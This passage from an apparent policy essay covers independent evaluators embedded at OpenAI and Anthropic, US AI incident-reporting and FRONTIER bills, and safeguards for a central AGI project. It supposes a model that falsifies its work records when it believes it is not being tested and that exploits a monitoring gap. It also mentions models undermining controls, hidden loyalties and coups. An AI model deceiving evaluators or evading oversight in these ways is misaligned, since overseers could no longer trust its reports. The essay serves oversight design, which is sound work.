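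Anthropic has moved faster. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture is a more doubtful choice because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it examines.

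OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it calls this a pilot. The terms differ between assessors, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of one set:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning.
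- OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce can tell readers if these affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

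Transluce takes no payment, and it acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes one of the more awkward conditions, which bars Apollo from publishing anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. He thinks the assessors are good choices but that the pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, mainly because OpenAI has so much say over who does the assessment and which staff they may talk to.

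Both criticisms are fair, but the right to describe what is missing is a real improvement on the summer's audit. If an evaluator reports that the company refused to share the training records, readers can discount the reassuring parts of the report.

Employees also have to feel able to talk to the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

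### Channels that don't depend on goodwill

Existing law doesn't guarantee that an employee on a secret project can find an overseer with access to it. One remedy would be to give named staff in an inspector general's office and a congressional committee access to every secret AI project from its first day. A draft defence bill proposes a smaller step, a programme for tracking and fixing AI incidents inside the Defense Department. The programme would include protected disclosures, though many details are vague (Brown, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*).

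Mandatory incident reporting would put the duty on the company as well. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub for voluntary reports. Several bills now before Congress would make reporting mandatory, but their definitions can leave out the most informative cases. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, so the bill might not have covered it.

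Secrecy also needs an end date much sooner than the default of ten years. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A similar rule for AI could make a classified test result public after six months unless a senior official renewed the secrecy in writing and told Congress.

A 2024 proposal published in Just Security would require officials to review important documents on national-security AI for release, including legal memos and studies of how well the systems work. If redactions would make a document unintelligible, the agency would have to write an unclassified summary. The model is the secret surveillance court's published opinions.

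### What the two bills would publish

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

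The part on frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including their rules for internal use of models. Each year an independent auditor would check whether the developer had followed its plan, and the developer would publish a redacted report. According to BillTrack50, developers would also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model, and the very largest would face continuing assessment by licensed organisations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

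Nothing had passed by 1 December. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to approve the summer's legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive, and that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

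The AI Incident Reporting Act is less far along. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 25 June, and in July it was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The bill would give developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The bill also covers near misses, in which only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

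The bill would get information to Congress quickly, but probably not to anyone else. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* describes the bill as protecting the reports from public disclosure, and mentions no duty to publish even a summary. Confidentiality may persuade companies to report more frankly, but publishing a yearly count of incidents by type would hardly reduce that benefit.

### Safeguards for a single AGI project

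A single American AGI project would have no domestic rivals to expose its faults, so its internal safeguards would matter more. Davidson and colleagues want any plan for one to include protections against a coup. Some of their wider recommendations could serve as safety features for a central project:

- Written rules forbid the AI to help anyone seize power, and several independent teams test whether it obeys them.
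- Auditors search the model, its training data and the training code for hidden loyalties.
- Security is strong enough to stop the project's own leaders from secretly using a version without safeguards.
- No one person can command enough military AI to stage a coup.

The third feature gives outsiders a role in security, which usually means keeping them away. For example, running an unrestricted copy of the model would require approval from two people in different institutions and an entry in a log that neither can erase. Hadshar and Davidson suggest sharing a central project's models with several companies, which would add outside engineers who might notice something wrong. Congress could put all these rules in a public law without revealing how the model works. But a rule against hidden loyalties would do little if the project's director picks the auditors, and nobody has tried these safeguards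 together.

### One finding, from test to public notice

Suppose evaluators inside a developer suspect that a new model deceives them. They give it 400 tasks that look like tests and 400 that look like ordinary work. It falsifies its record of what it did in none of the first set and in 12 of the second, or 3%. If it really cheated at the same 3% rate in both settings, the chance of seeing no cases in 400 tests would be:

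0.97<sup>400</sup> ≈ 0.000005, or about 5 in a million

So the model very probably behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. With the proposals combined, the finding could travel like this:

1. **Within two days**, the evaluators and a company security officer divide the file. They lock up the clues by which the model recognises a test and the gap in monitoring that it used. The behaviour and the figures go into a separate report.
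2. **Within a week**, the developer reports the finding to the Commerce Department. If officials rank it among the most serious cases, they tell congressional leaders within 48 hours.
3. **Over the next three weeks**, a second team repeats the experiment in a secure room with new tasks, while the company works on a fix.
4. **After 30 days**, the evaluators publish the name of the model, what it did, how often, whether customers are using it and what kind of material they have left out.
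5. **After six months**, the remaining details become public unless a senior official renews the secrecy and tells Congress why.

A rival developer could start checking its own models after a month, and a customer could stop relying on the model's summaries. Neither would learn how to get past the monitoring.

Under current arrangements, disclosure would stop much earlier. If OpenAI used the model only internally, Transluce could report the result to the board's safety committee but could not publish it. The result might reach Congress under the AI Incident Reporting Act, depending on how officials applied the bill to behaviour during a test.

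### Capture and leaks

Cleared auditors may come to see things as their clients do, and the Pentagon could capture research centres in the same way. Brundage and colleagues propose limits on auditors' financial ties and a body to accredit auditors and remove bad ones, like the one that oversees American accountants. Sending two teams that answer to different institutions would also help, because if one team ignored a fault, the public might still learn of it through the other.

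Publishing part of the information can also reveal more than intended. Suppose the secret threshold is somewhere between 0 and 100, and officials announce whether each model is above it. A developer that knew its models' approximate scores could submit one at 50, then one at 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After seven answers it would know the threshold to within one point, because 100 ÷ 2<sup>7</sup> is about 0.8. Officials could prevent most of this by limiting how many versions a developer may submit, changing the tasks and publishing results in yearly batches. Redacted reports have a similar problem, since readers can sometimes work out a missing passage from the surrounding text. These risks justify care in publishing test results and exploits, but they hardly apply to legal authority or the rules for choosing partners.

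### When the executive controls the clearances

The most serious objection is that an administration could shut out an unwelcome auditor by denying or revoking a clearance, and courts rarely review those decisions.

| Design | If officials deny or revoke clearances |
|---|---|
| Research centres as assessors | Fails, because the same government also pays them |
| Audits of classified projects | Fails |
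| Cleared channels for employees | Mostly fails, though members of Congress need no clearance |
| Automatic end dates | Partly survives, because officials must act to keep the secret |
| Evaluators inside companies, on unclassified work | Survives if the company keeps its promise |
| Published thresholds and partner criteria | Survives if Congress puts them in law |
| Public audit and incident reports on private work | Survives if a law requires them |

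Congress could strengthen the designs that fail. Under the Supreme Court's rule, judges don't review clearance decisions unless Congress specifically provides otherwise, so a law could let a judge hear an auditor's appeal. Congress could also require an agency to tell both parties' committee leaders whenever it removes an auditor. A president might challenge the right to appeal as an intrusion on his constitutional powers, and it isn't clear who would win.

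The designs that survive also have a weakness, because officials can bring more work under classification by doing it themselves or paying for it. It therefore matters who tests a model first. If evaluators without clearances do so under a private agreement, and publish their findings before anyone gives the report to an agency, officials could classify a later government test but would generally have no power under the classification order to classify the first one.
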